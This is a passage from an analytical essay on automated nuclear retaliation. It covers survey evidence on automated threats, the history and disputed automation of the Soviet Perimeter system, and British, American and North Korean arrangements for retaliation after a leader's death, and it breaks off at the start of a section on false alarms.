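Respondents risked nothing by choosing defiance or surrender on a questionnaire. MPs are closer to power than the public, but in a real crisis a prime minister would decide using military advice and secret intelligence, and under pressure from allies. Weeks after the MP survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said publicly that Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time, but their own samples differed on whether automation made the threat more believable.

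The war in Ukraine suggests that fear of escalation affects public opinion outside invented scenarios. Researchers at LMU Munich and the University of Konstanz found that majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy favored military support for Ukraine, but that the danger of nuclear escalation reduced that support.

Real threats are also usually vaguer than the explicit ones in the experiments. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) covers more than 400 statements and actions by the two sides, and most of the Russian ones served to heighten a sense of uncontrollable nuclear risk. In practice, the alternative to an automated threat may therefore be an ambiguous one. The automated threat looks stronger than an ambiguous one, since support for defiance among MPs was 13.3 points lower.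 But it would also provoke the backlash that the public showed towards explicit threats.

Threats may also lose force when repeated. Perkovich (2026) cites a count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024, and describes a dispute over whether they were bluffs that the West should have ignored. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that such threats limited American aid under President Biden but had backfired by late October 2025. A survey measures the first reaction to a new kind of threat, before repetition can weaken it. An automated threat could lose credibility faster than most. A leader who does not act on a vague warning can claim that nobody crossed the line, but if a supposedly automatic launcher does not fire after the first NATO air strike, NATO will know the threat was a bluff.

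All three surveys sampled Britons and described the same invasion. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to Estonia, both of which should make it less likely to back down. But Russia has made nuclear threats before and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes its threats easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz think these features roughly cancel out. A country without nuclear weapons, or one with no duty to defend the victim, might give in more readily.

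### Coercion is different from retaliation for a nuclear attack

The launcher in the surveys would fire nuclear weapons in response to conventional strikes on an invading Russian army, so Russia would be the first to use them. Sceptics of nuclear coercion think threats of this kind rarely work. They cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir but couldn't make India accept the incursion, although both countries had nuclear weapons. If automation can strengthen even this kind of threat, the danger that Schwartz and Horowitz describe is real. They advise states against building these systems.

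The result is weaker evidence about a launcher that responds only to nuclear attack. A threat to answer nuclear strikes on one's own cities is already easier to believe, so automation has less doubt to remove. The doubt also has a different source. In the Estonia scenario, Putin is able to give the order but might choose not to, whereas a decapitation strike might leave no one to give it. None of the three surveys tested how far a machine would persuade an attacker that retaliation would follow even then.

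## What did the Soviet Union build?

Soviet planners spent two decades working on how to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders before they could give the order, and they built Perimeter to solve this problem. Former Soviet officers and engineers disagree about how much of it was automatic. Few official documents are public, so most of the evidence comes from memoirs and from interviews given after the Cold War.

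### From Signal to Perimeter

For most of the 1960s, Soviet commanders would have sent launch orders over general military cable and radio. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that they expected a crisis to give them time to send orders and, if necessary, delegate authority. In 1967 the Soviet Union began work on a dedicated system called Signal. Headquarters could use it to send about 30 ready-made orders to missile units, where people still had to carry them out.

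In the same period, rival missile designers were arguing over strategy so bitterly that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". The government set up a commission, which recommended that Soviet forces absorb an attack and then retaliate. This required missiles in hardened silos and a command network that could still reach them after the first warheads had landed. Planners also considered launch on warning and rejected it. The Soviet Union had no radars near the United States, so its leaders would have had very little time to decide. One participant told Podvig that the designers of the new network wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

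David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), dates Soviet fear of a decapitation strike, one that would kill the country's leaders, to the late 1970s. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), he linked this fear to NATO's plan to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, said the Pershings could have been meant only for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

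However, the defence ministry ordered Perimeter's development in 1974, several years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershings, so the missiles cannot have been the original reason for it. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, pointed to an earlier American project in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, an interview study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995). He said that in the early 1970s the United States had begun developing flying command posts that could activate launch commands, and that the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system" in 1977.

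Other sources give later dates. Flight tests of Perimeter's command rocket began in 1979. The system entered service in January 1985, although tests continued until 1986. Katayev recalled that it was working by the early 1980s. These dates may refer to different stages, since the military could have had usable rockets and radio links before it formally accepted the whole system.

The command rocket carried a radio transmitter in place of a nuclear warhead, much like an American system of the same period. Missilery.info, a site on the history of Soviet missiles, reports that the test programme set aside ten rockets, but the state commission was satisfied after seven launches, of which six succeeded fully and one partly. For the tests, engineers fitted ordinary missiles of three types with extra antennas and new receivers, and these missiles launched from operational sites on orders from a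 command rocket in flight. Engineers later modified the rest of the force in the same way.

### From alarm to launch

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop Perimeter, gives the fullest public account of the procedure in his book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). Podvig relies on this book for much of his reconstruction.

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to enable it by sending a "preliminary command". If the early-warning system raised an alarm and the General Staff judged it valid, the duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals, known as "nuclear suitcases". The command opened the channels for a launch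 order but did not order a launch, so Podvig thinks leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to send it.

The command centres would then wait for confirmation, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Surviving leaders could decide whether to retaliate. Podvig cites a Soviet official's view that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as a probable accident and not retaliated.

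The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case nobody in Moscow could give the order to launch. The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself. The post could do so only after it had confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

Yarynich gave *Wired* magazine more detail about these checks. After a senior official had switched Perimeter on, it would monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found any, it would test the communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, because officials who could order a counter-attack were presumably alive. If the links were dead, it would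 transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a bunker shaped like a globe.

If those officers decided to retaliate, they would launch the command rockets to fly over the country broadcasting the order. Surviving missiles in silos would then fire without any action by their own crews, so the officers in the bunker would have been the last people able to stop those missiles from launching. Later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers, according to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*. On this account Perimeter is only semi-automatic, because the officers decide whether to retaliate.

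The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. The rockets have a test history and a known design. Four former officials described sensors that would detect nuclear explosions, though each gave a slightly different list, and one of them said the automatic trigger never went into use. The account of the shutdown timer comes from Yarynich's interview, and the details of the bunker crew come from Hoffman. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. Operators under orders to launch as soon as the conditions were met would have been much less of a safeguard than operators who were free to weigh the situation.

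Many retellings also go back to the same few people. Dill (2015), in *C3*, for instance, records that the online copy of Yarynich's book comes from one that Bruce Blair lent to her colleagues. Blair, a former American missile launch officer and analyst, brought Perimeter to wide public attention. Agreement between Yarynich, Blair and Podvig is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between three unconnected people would be.

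### Was there a fully automatic version?

Blair (1993) revealed the system in a *New York Times* article, "Russia's Doomsday Machine". He wrote that the system would trigger "automatic launching" if communication with the national leadership was lost and there were signs of nuclear explosions. *The Independent* reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

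Korobushin had already gone further in his interview of December 1992, saying that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set off the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

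Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a central Soviet missile institute, gave Hines and colleagues a different account nine months later. He said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeyev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who later described the device as being in service.

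General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine from 1984 to 1990, also said that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger. He said it rejected the idea because the military thought such triggers were too dangerous, and because better early warning and missiles kept at higher readiness had made them unnecessary.

| Source | Role | Account of automatic launch | Does a person make the final decision? |
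|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Strategic Rocket Forces general | In place, but off except in a crisis | No |
| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff adviser | Considered and rejected | Not stated |
| Katayev, 1993 | Central Committee adviser | Sensor trigger working by the early 1980s, but "not completely automatic" | People switch it on; the rest is unclear |
| Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer | Designed, then rejected by Akhromeyev | Not stated |
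| Yarynich, 2003 and 2009 | Officer who worked on Perimeter | Machines transfer authority to a bunker crew | Yes |
| Blair, 1993 and 2007 | American analyst | "Automatic" in 1993, "semi-automatic" by 2007 | No in 1993; unclear in 2007 |
| Hoffman, 2009 | American journalist | Planners drew up full automation and thought it crazy | Yes |
| Podvig, 2006 to 2026 | Analyst of Russian nuclear forces | Possible in principle, never operated | Yes |

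The two witnesses who said that the trigger existed were not independent, because Korobushin gave his interview in Katayev's office and Katayev took part in the conversation. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately for this reason, but did not always manage it. They also wrote up the Korobushin and Surikov interviews from notes, so the fine distinction between "automatic" and "automated" could easily have been lost. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* made the study public only years later.

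A document from the time is better evidence than any of these recollections. Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), reproduced a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. He probably would not have written this if such a system had just entered service. The date also fits Surikov's story, since Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. However, officials could have changed their minds after 1985, and Korobushin was speaking in 1992 about what existed "right now".

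Much of the contradiction disappears if the equipment could run automatically but the leadership never let it. Podvig has moved towards this view. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union "never built" the automatic system. By 2026 he wrote that an automatic mode had existed in the 1980s, though the military did not operate the system that way. Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do, and Danilevich what the leadership had refused to permit. Surikov's claim is harder to reconcile with this explanation, unless his sensor trigger was one design and the military found another way to connect the same signals.

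Podvig doubts that it matters much whether, at the last step, an officer deep inside a mountain turns a key on seeing a red light or the signal from the light goes straight to the key's circuit. He is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when machines assess the early-warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command.

He is right if the officer has been trained to obey the light. But Soviet officers did not always obey. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an alert order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and officers at all but one recognised it as an error and ignored it. The bunker crew would have had a harder task, because they would have been cut off from Moscow while their instruments indicated nuclear explosions. They could still have noticed a faulty sensor or tried another way to reach Moscow, which an automatic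 circuit could do only if its designers had provided for it.

### Did Perimeter restrain Soviet leaders?

Some of the people behind Perimeter defend it as a safety measure. Yarynich argued that it protected against hasty decisions by Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning was real and the leadership died. Alexander Zheleznyakov made the same argument to Nicholas Thompson, the *Wired* journalist whose interviews with former Soviet officials are the basis of ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). Zheleznyakov said that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

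To illustrate with invented numbers, a leader might think that a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and that a real attack would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone able to order a reply. If the leader waits, there is a 5 per cent chance that the country will be hit and unable to respond. Launching at once removes that risk, but carries a 90 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If Perimeter would work four times out of five, the risk from waiting falls to 1 per cent. A false alarm would do no harm, because no warheads would land and the reserve post's conditions would not be met. In Podvig's judgement, the General Staff could at worst have responded to the 1983 false alarm by sending the preliminary command.

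How much restraint Perimeter added depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it, and the sources conflict on that too. Podvig holds that the main plan since the early 1970s had been to retaliate after an attack. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to retaliate while an attack was under way, but it still expected to wait for the first explosions. If so, leaders were under little pressure to launch on warning even without Perimeter, and the system supported a cautious policy they had already chosen.

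Korobushin said the Soviet force's main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an American launch. Satellites would give about 30 minutes' notice, and radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Orders took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide after the radar confirmation, they would have had less than three minutes to spare, so they would have had good reason to want a system that made it safe to wait.

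Part of this disagreement may be about words. Korobushin called the plan an *otvetno-vstrechnyi* strike, which the interviewers translated as "retaliatory-meeting". A Soviet note published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) defines the term as retaliation during an attack, after some warheads have landed, and treats their impact as confirmation of the attack. Korobushin's mention of radar confirmation does not fit this definition, so he may have been describing the fastest launch the system could manage rather than the one leaders planned to order.

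Surikov's testimony is the hardest to reconcile with the restraint argument. He said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first if war seemed certain, because well-informed leaders did not believe that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. He did not say when they held this view, but he discussed submarine missiles that became accurate enough for such a strike only in the late 1980s. If he was right, those leaders still had little confidence in retaliation after Perimeter had been in service for several years. Korobushin flatly denied that anyone on the Soviet side could have started a nuclear war.

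Secrecy weakens the restraint argument less than the deterrence argument, because a system can reassure its owners even if no one else knows about it. This could explain why the Soviet Union built Perimeter and never announced it. But the Soviet Union was also secretive by habit. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain any of its nuclear command procedures to Washington, and he doubts that Washington would have believed an explanation. American officials were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

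Keeping Perimeter secret also made restraint harder. An American planner who had never heard of it might still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Soviet leaders faced the danger of such an attack in every crisis, and that danger made them want to act quickly.

Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, which would have ended the secrecy. But his proposal would also have removed one of the safeguards. Normally the leadership would send the preliminary command only after an alarm. Under the proposal, the leadership would presumably have sent it at the start of a crisis, perhaps days before any alarm. A machine would then have monitored for explosions and a loss of communications, with nobody assessing the wider situation. The proposal could have made the Soviet threat more effective while lengthening the period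 in which a fault might start a war.

The restraint argument therefore describes a real advantage of waiting with a backup in place, but a bunker crew can provide that advantage without automatic launch. The argument comes largely from people with a professional attachment to the system. It concerns Perimeter's purpose, and no Soviet leader is known to have made a decision because of it.

### Perimeter since the Cold War

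Russia kept the system. In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was operational. But in 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the force's main staff, said it might become ineffective after the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned land-based missiles that could reach Russia from Europe within minutes. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was.

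Russian politicians have also begun to use the system's reputation as a threat. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, referred to the "Dead Hand" in an online exchange with President Trump. Trump announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. Americans had known about the system for three decades, and Medvedev's reminder did not make Trump more cautious, at least in public.

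In September 2026, Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center based on more than two million Russian procurement documents. They show that between 2018 and 2024 the military greatly expanded Object 1335, a command bunker inside the Ural mountain Kosvinsky Kamen. It bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Esina (2026), writing in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, repeated the findings and quoted the American arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thought that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities.

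The documents are good evidence of construction, but they do not show that Russia had ever switched the system off. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) includes Podvig's objection that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never deactivated. He points to a chronology of the bunker on a poster that the Dossier Center found. Engineers proposed a command post with "absolute" protection in the late 1970s, chose a mountain whose rock lets radio signals through, and began building in 1982. Work has continued since. Podvig also does not see the upgrade as a sign of paranoia, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack, and Object 1335 is only one of several reserve posts, some of them airborne.

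The upgrade bears on the old dispute about automation. Major General Victor Khalin, who took part in modernising the bunker after 2005, has written that the system can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In Russian military usage, "automated" means that the system assists an operator, and "automatic" means that it works without one. Khalin's statement is the clearest recent testimony that Russia has the technical means to retaliate without a human decision at the moment of launch. It does not show whether Russian leaders have ever approved the automatic mode, or in what circumstances they would switch it on.

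Russia may also rely less than the Soviet Union did on waiting for an attack to land before retaliating. Since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to mass launches of other aerospace weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain and that the underlying procedures have changed little. If leaders do now plan to fire before any warhead lands, Perimeter would be a fallback for the missiles they failed to launch in time.

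## How do other nuclear states plan to retaliate if their leaders are killed?

A state that fears an attack on its leaders has to decide in advance who could order retaliation if they are killed. The Soviet system Perimeter passed that authority to officers in a bunker. The United States has relied on successors to the president and on generals with advance permission, and Britain relies on sealed letters aboard its submarines. North Korea has gone further on paper, with a 2022 law that calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike.

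### Successors, aircraft and rockets

If an American president dies, the presidency, and with it command of nuclear weapons, passes to the vice-president. Next in line are the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. This keeps a civilian in charge, but it can be slow, because the successor has to learn of the death, reach the military and prove their identity. When a gunman wounded President Reagan in March 1981, Vice-President Bush was on an aeroplane, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although he was fourth in line. During a missile attack, similar confusion could last longer than the 30 minutes the warheads take to arrive.

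The order also has to reach the weapons. From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, always had a command aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air. It carried a general who would have survived an attack on the command's headquarters in Nebraska. From 1967, crews on these aircraft could also launch land-based missiles by radio.

The Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from 1963 to 1991, was a further backup that used radio-carrying rockets like Perimeter's. A crew would record the launch order and fire a rocket, which would broadcast the recording to American forces over a wide area. Unlike Perimeter's rockets, the American ones could not launch missiles directly, so the crews who received the message still had to check its codes and turn their keys.

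Aircraft and rockets protect communication between the person who gives the order and the people who carry it out, but they don't help if no one with the authority to give the order survives. President Eisenhower addressed that problem by delegating the authority in advance.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

American predelegation, the practice of authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, began with air defence. In the mid-1950s Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend US territory against air attack, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes later war plans to fire thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons at Soviet bombers.

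Eisenhower then accepted broader instructions for responding to attacks that left no time or means to consult higher authority. He issued guidelines in May 1957, and officials spent much of the next three years turning them into orders for a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. He approved the instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

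The predelegation instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles fired at it by a submarine, and major attacks, nuclear or conventional, on large American forces abroad. Burr points out that the commander in Europe could therefore have started a nuclear war himself if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set two conditions for the commander of Strategic Air Command to retaliate on his own for a nuclear attack on the United States. The attack had to have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and the commander had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. The order survives in censored form as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Its conditions resemble those the Soviet Union later set for Perimeter's reserve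 post, and a computer could have tested for both. But a general could also doubt the evidence, wait for another report or decide that retaliation would serve no purpose.

A February 1957 draft, The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, also limited any strike to necessary weapons and military targets, and required the commander to report to the president immediately. The commander's authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a lawful successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

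Eisenhower knew the arrangement was risky. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He kept tightening the wording so that nobody could assume authority "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

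He also insisted on secrecy. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would find out anyway and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. The existence of the instructions became public only in the early 1980s, so until then they could add little to deterrence.

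### How far did the authority spread?

Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation in 1959 and 1960, describes much looser control than Eisenhower wanted. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls learning that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had given his subordinates similar authority. Radio contact between Hawaii and Washington often failed for part of the day, as did Felt's links with forces further west. The officer in charge of an air base in South Korea told Ellsberg that he would send off his nuclear-armed aircraft without orders if he thought they were in danger, because any commander had the right to protect his forces.

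This is one man's recollection, written down decades later, but the logic is plausible. A commander who needs advance authority because he may lose contact with Washington has the same reason to give it to officers who may lose contact with him.

The number of people who hold this authority affects both the chance of retaliation and the chance of a mistaken strike. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each commander has a 30 per cent chance of surviving an attack and staying in contact with his weapons, and a one-in-1,000 chance of using them by mistake during a crisis, independently of the others. With seven commanders, the chance that at least one could retaliate is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 per cent, and the chance of a mistaken strike is about 0.7 per cent. With 70 commanders, retaliation is almost certain, but the chance of a mistaken strike rises to nearly 7 per cent. Most of the benefit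 comes from the first few commanders, but each additional one still adds to the risk.

The documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's predelegation instructions, and unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has had at least one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine. The letters tell the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister and the deputies chosen to stand in. They stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed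 several people involved, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the captain and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

A British prime minister who writes a letter to a submarine captain, like a leader who switches on an automated retaliation system, decides how to respond before an attack and without knowing its circumstances. But the captain still has to judge whether the government has been destroyed, reportedly by checking, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Several officers then have to cooperate to launch. They don't need a code from London, so Britain relies on their discipline to prevent an unauthorised launch.

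Britain acknowledges that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the letter orders retaliation and that the captain would obey. That is well above the chance needed to deter an attack in the earlier model, which was 1 per cent for an all-out reply and 20 per cent for a limited one. A prime minister who has decided against retaliation can therefore still deter an attack, as long as nobody finds out.

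This arrangement works because the captain can wait hours or days to learn what has happened. An enemy who cannot find the submarine cannot destroy its missiles in the meantime. A false alarm would probably become obvious during the wait, since British cities would still be standing and broadcasting.

Submarines have weaknesses too. Radio reaches them poorly at depth, so a crew that hears nothing can't be sure its country has been destroyed. And if a state has only one submarine on patrol, an enemy that tracks and sinks it prevents any retaliation by submarine.

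### What does "automatic" mean in North Korea's law?

North Korea depends on Kim Jong Un for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and its enemies have made plans with that in mind. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for striking the North's missiles, and possibly its senior leaders, if an attack appears imminent (Smith, 2022, *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*). Kim cited the plan by name when he presented North Korea's new nuclear law in September 2022.

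Under North Korea's law, if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command and control system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The attack does not have to be nuclear, and the command system does not have to be destroyed first. A conventional missile aimed at Kim's headquarters could meet this condition, and launching in response would make North Korea the first to use nuclear weapons.

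"Automatically" could mean that a machine launches by itself, that officers must follow a standing order without further debate, or that someone sends a prepared signal once Kim is dead. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu says he thinks the clause describes something like Perimeter and that reading it as delegation goes too far. He thinks North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long term. But he describes Perimeter as launching automatically, which most of the evidence contradicts.

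*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korea, expects a standing order to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets, with no review by surviving leaders. The law also creates a command body to assist Kim "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution", which implies that people would take part. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Smith interviewed, also thought a technical fail-deadly system unlikely for the time being. He suggested that a senior party official might confirm Kim's death, which would release the weapons.

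A machine like Perimeter may not suit North Korea. Perimeter's sensors were meant to detect nuclear explosions, but an attack on Kim might well be conventional. A machine could instead treat silence from headquarters as the trigger, but then a communications failure could set off a launch when there had been no attack. Judging that the command system is in danger while it still works requires some understanding of the wider situation. North Korea has also spread its weapons across mobile launchers, which crews have to move and prepare. If it stores warheads apart from their missiles, as 38 North considers possible, units would have to attach the warheads before any signal could launch the weapons.

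The law therefore most likely means a standing order that someone releases by signal. Such an order may not be much safer than a machine, because officers ordered to fire at once could act on the same false report that would mislead a computer. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the law greatly raises the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication.

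### Has North Korea changed the rule since 2022?

In March 2026 North Korea amended its constitution to let its leader delegate nuclear authority. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, who "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state command body, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*. The translation omits two articles, but the rest contains no clause about an automatic strike. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that North Korea itself put the revised constitution online that November.

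North Korea's nuclear law has promised an automatic strike since 2022, although some press reports in May 2026 presented the promise as new. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* cited a South Korean intelligence briefing on a "revised" Article 3 of the law, and linked the revision to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in American and Israeli strikes. The assembly may have amended the law, but the sentence the article quoted is almost identical to the 2022 text.

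Analysts disagree about whether delegation was new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls the article North Korea's first mention of delegation, and says it is unclear whether Kim would delegate in practice. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably publicises plans that had existed for years, and traces delegation to the 2022 law. That law's wording supports the institute's view, because it gives the command body only the task of assisting Kim, though secret plans for delegation could still predate the article.

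The amendment is further evidence that North Korea has no automatic launcher, since a government with a working one would have less reason to pass authority to a committee. But Kim would have to delegate before he died. He might do so too late for the authority to reach the committee, or so early that he lost control of a crisis he might have survived.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares the main arrangements and includes a fully automatic launcher for contrast. The ratings are rough because much depends on procedures that governments keep secret.

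| Arrangement | Speed once the leader is dead | Risk of unauthorised use | Risk of mistaken use | Visibility to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of succession | Slow; officials must find and identify the successor | Low | Low if the weapons can wait | Public |
| Airborne command post | Minutes, if someone with authority is aboard or in contact | Low to moderate | Moderate; information may be poor | Aircraft visible, authority secret |
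| Predelegation | Minutes | Moderate; rises as more people hold authority | Moderate; commanders may see only part of the situation | Secret in the American case |
| Letter of last resort | Hours or days | Low, but depends on the crew | Low, because the captain can wait | Existence public, contents secret |
| North Korea's prepared order | Minutes for weapons that are ready | Low until units receive usable weapons | High if officers may not reconsider | Law public, procedure secret |
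| Fully automatic launcher | Almost immediate | Low for officers; depends on who can switch it on or alter it | Depends on the sensors and threshold; nobody checks the result | Hard to prove |

A state can deter an adversary without revealing every detail of its plans. In January 2003 India announced that it had approved alternative chains of command for nuclear retaliation, but did not name the people in them. The announcement gives an attacker reason to doubt that killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation, without identifying the other people in the chain of command.

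The human arrangements require a leader to trust other people, which is harder for a dictator. According to a 2022 analysis by 38 North, Kim might create a rival if he named a successor, and he has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did. A rigid order to retaliate if he is killed avoids both problems. But if enemies doubt that the order would get through, it gives them a strong reason to target Kim himself.

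A named successor might choose survival over retaliation, which makes the threat less credible. But a successor would also have the authority to negotiate an end to the war.

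## What would past false alarms have done to an automatic system?

American and Soviet warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and each time people decided against retaliation. Four of these alarms are documented well enough to work out roughly what an automated retaliation system would have done, which depends largely on its trigger. A system with a missile-warning trigger would launch when the warning system reported incoming missiles. One with a detonation trigger, like Perimeter, would wait for nuclear explosions on home soil and a loss of contact with the leadership.

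Most false indications never became serious. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 3,703 routine conferences between American command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Warning satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the final level, which brings in the president.

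### The test scenario of 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and its alternate command centre showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into NORAD's live warning computer. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the apparent attack had all the characteristics of a strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

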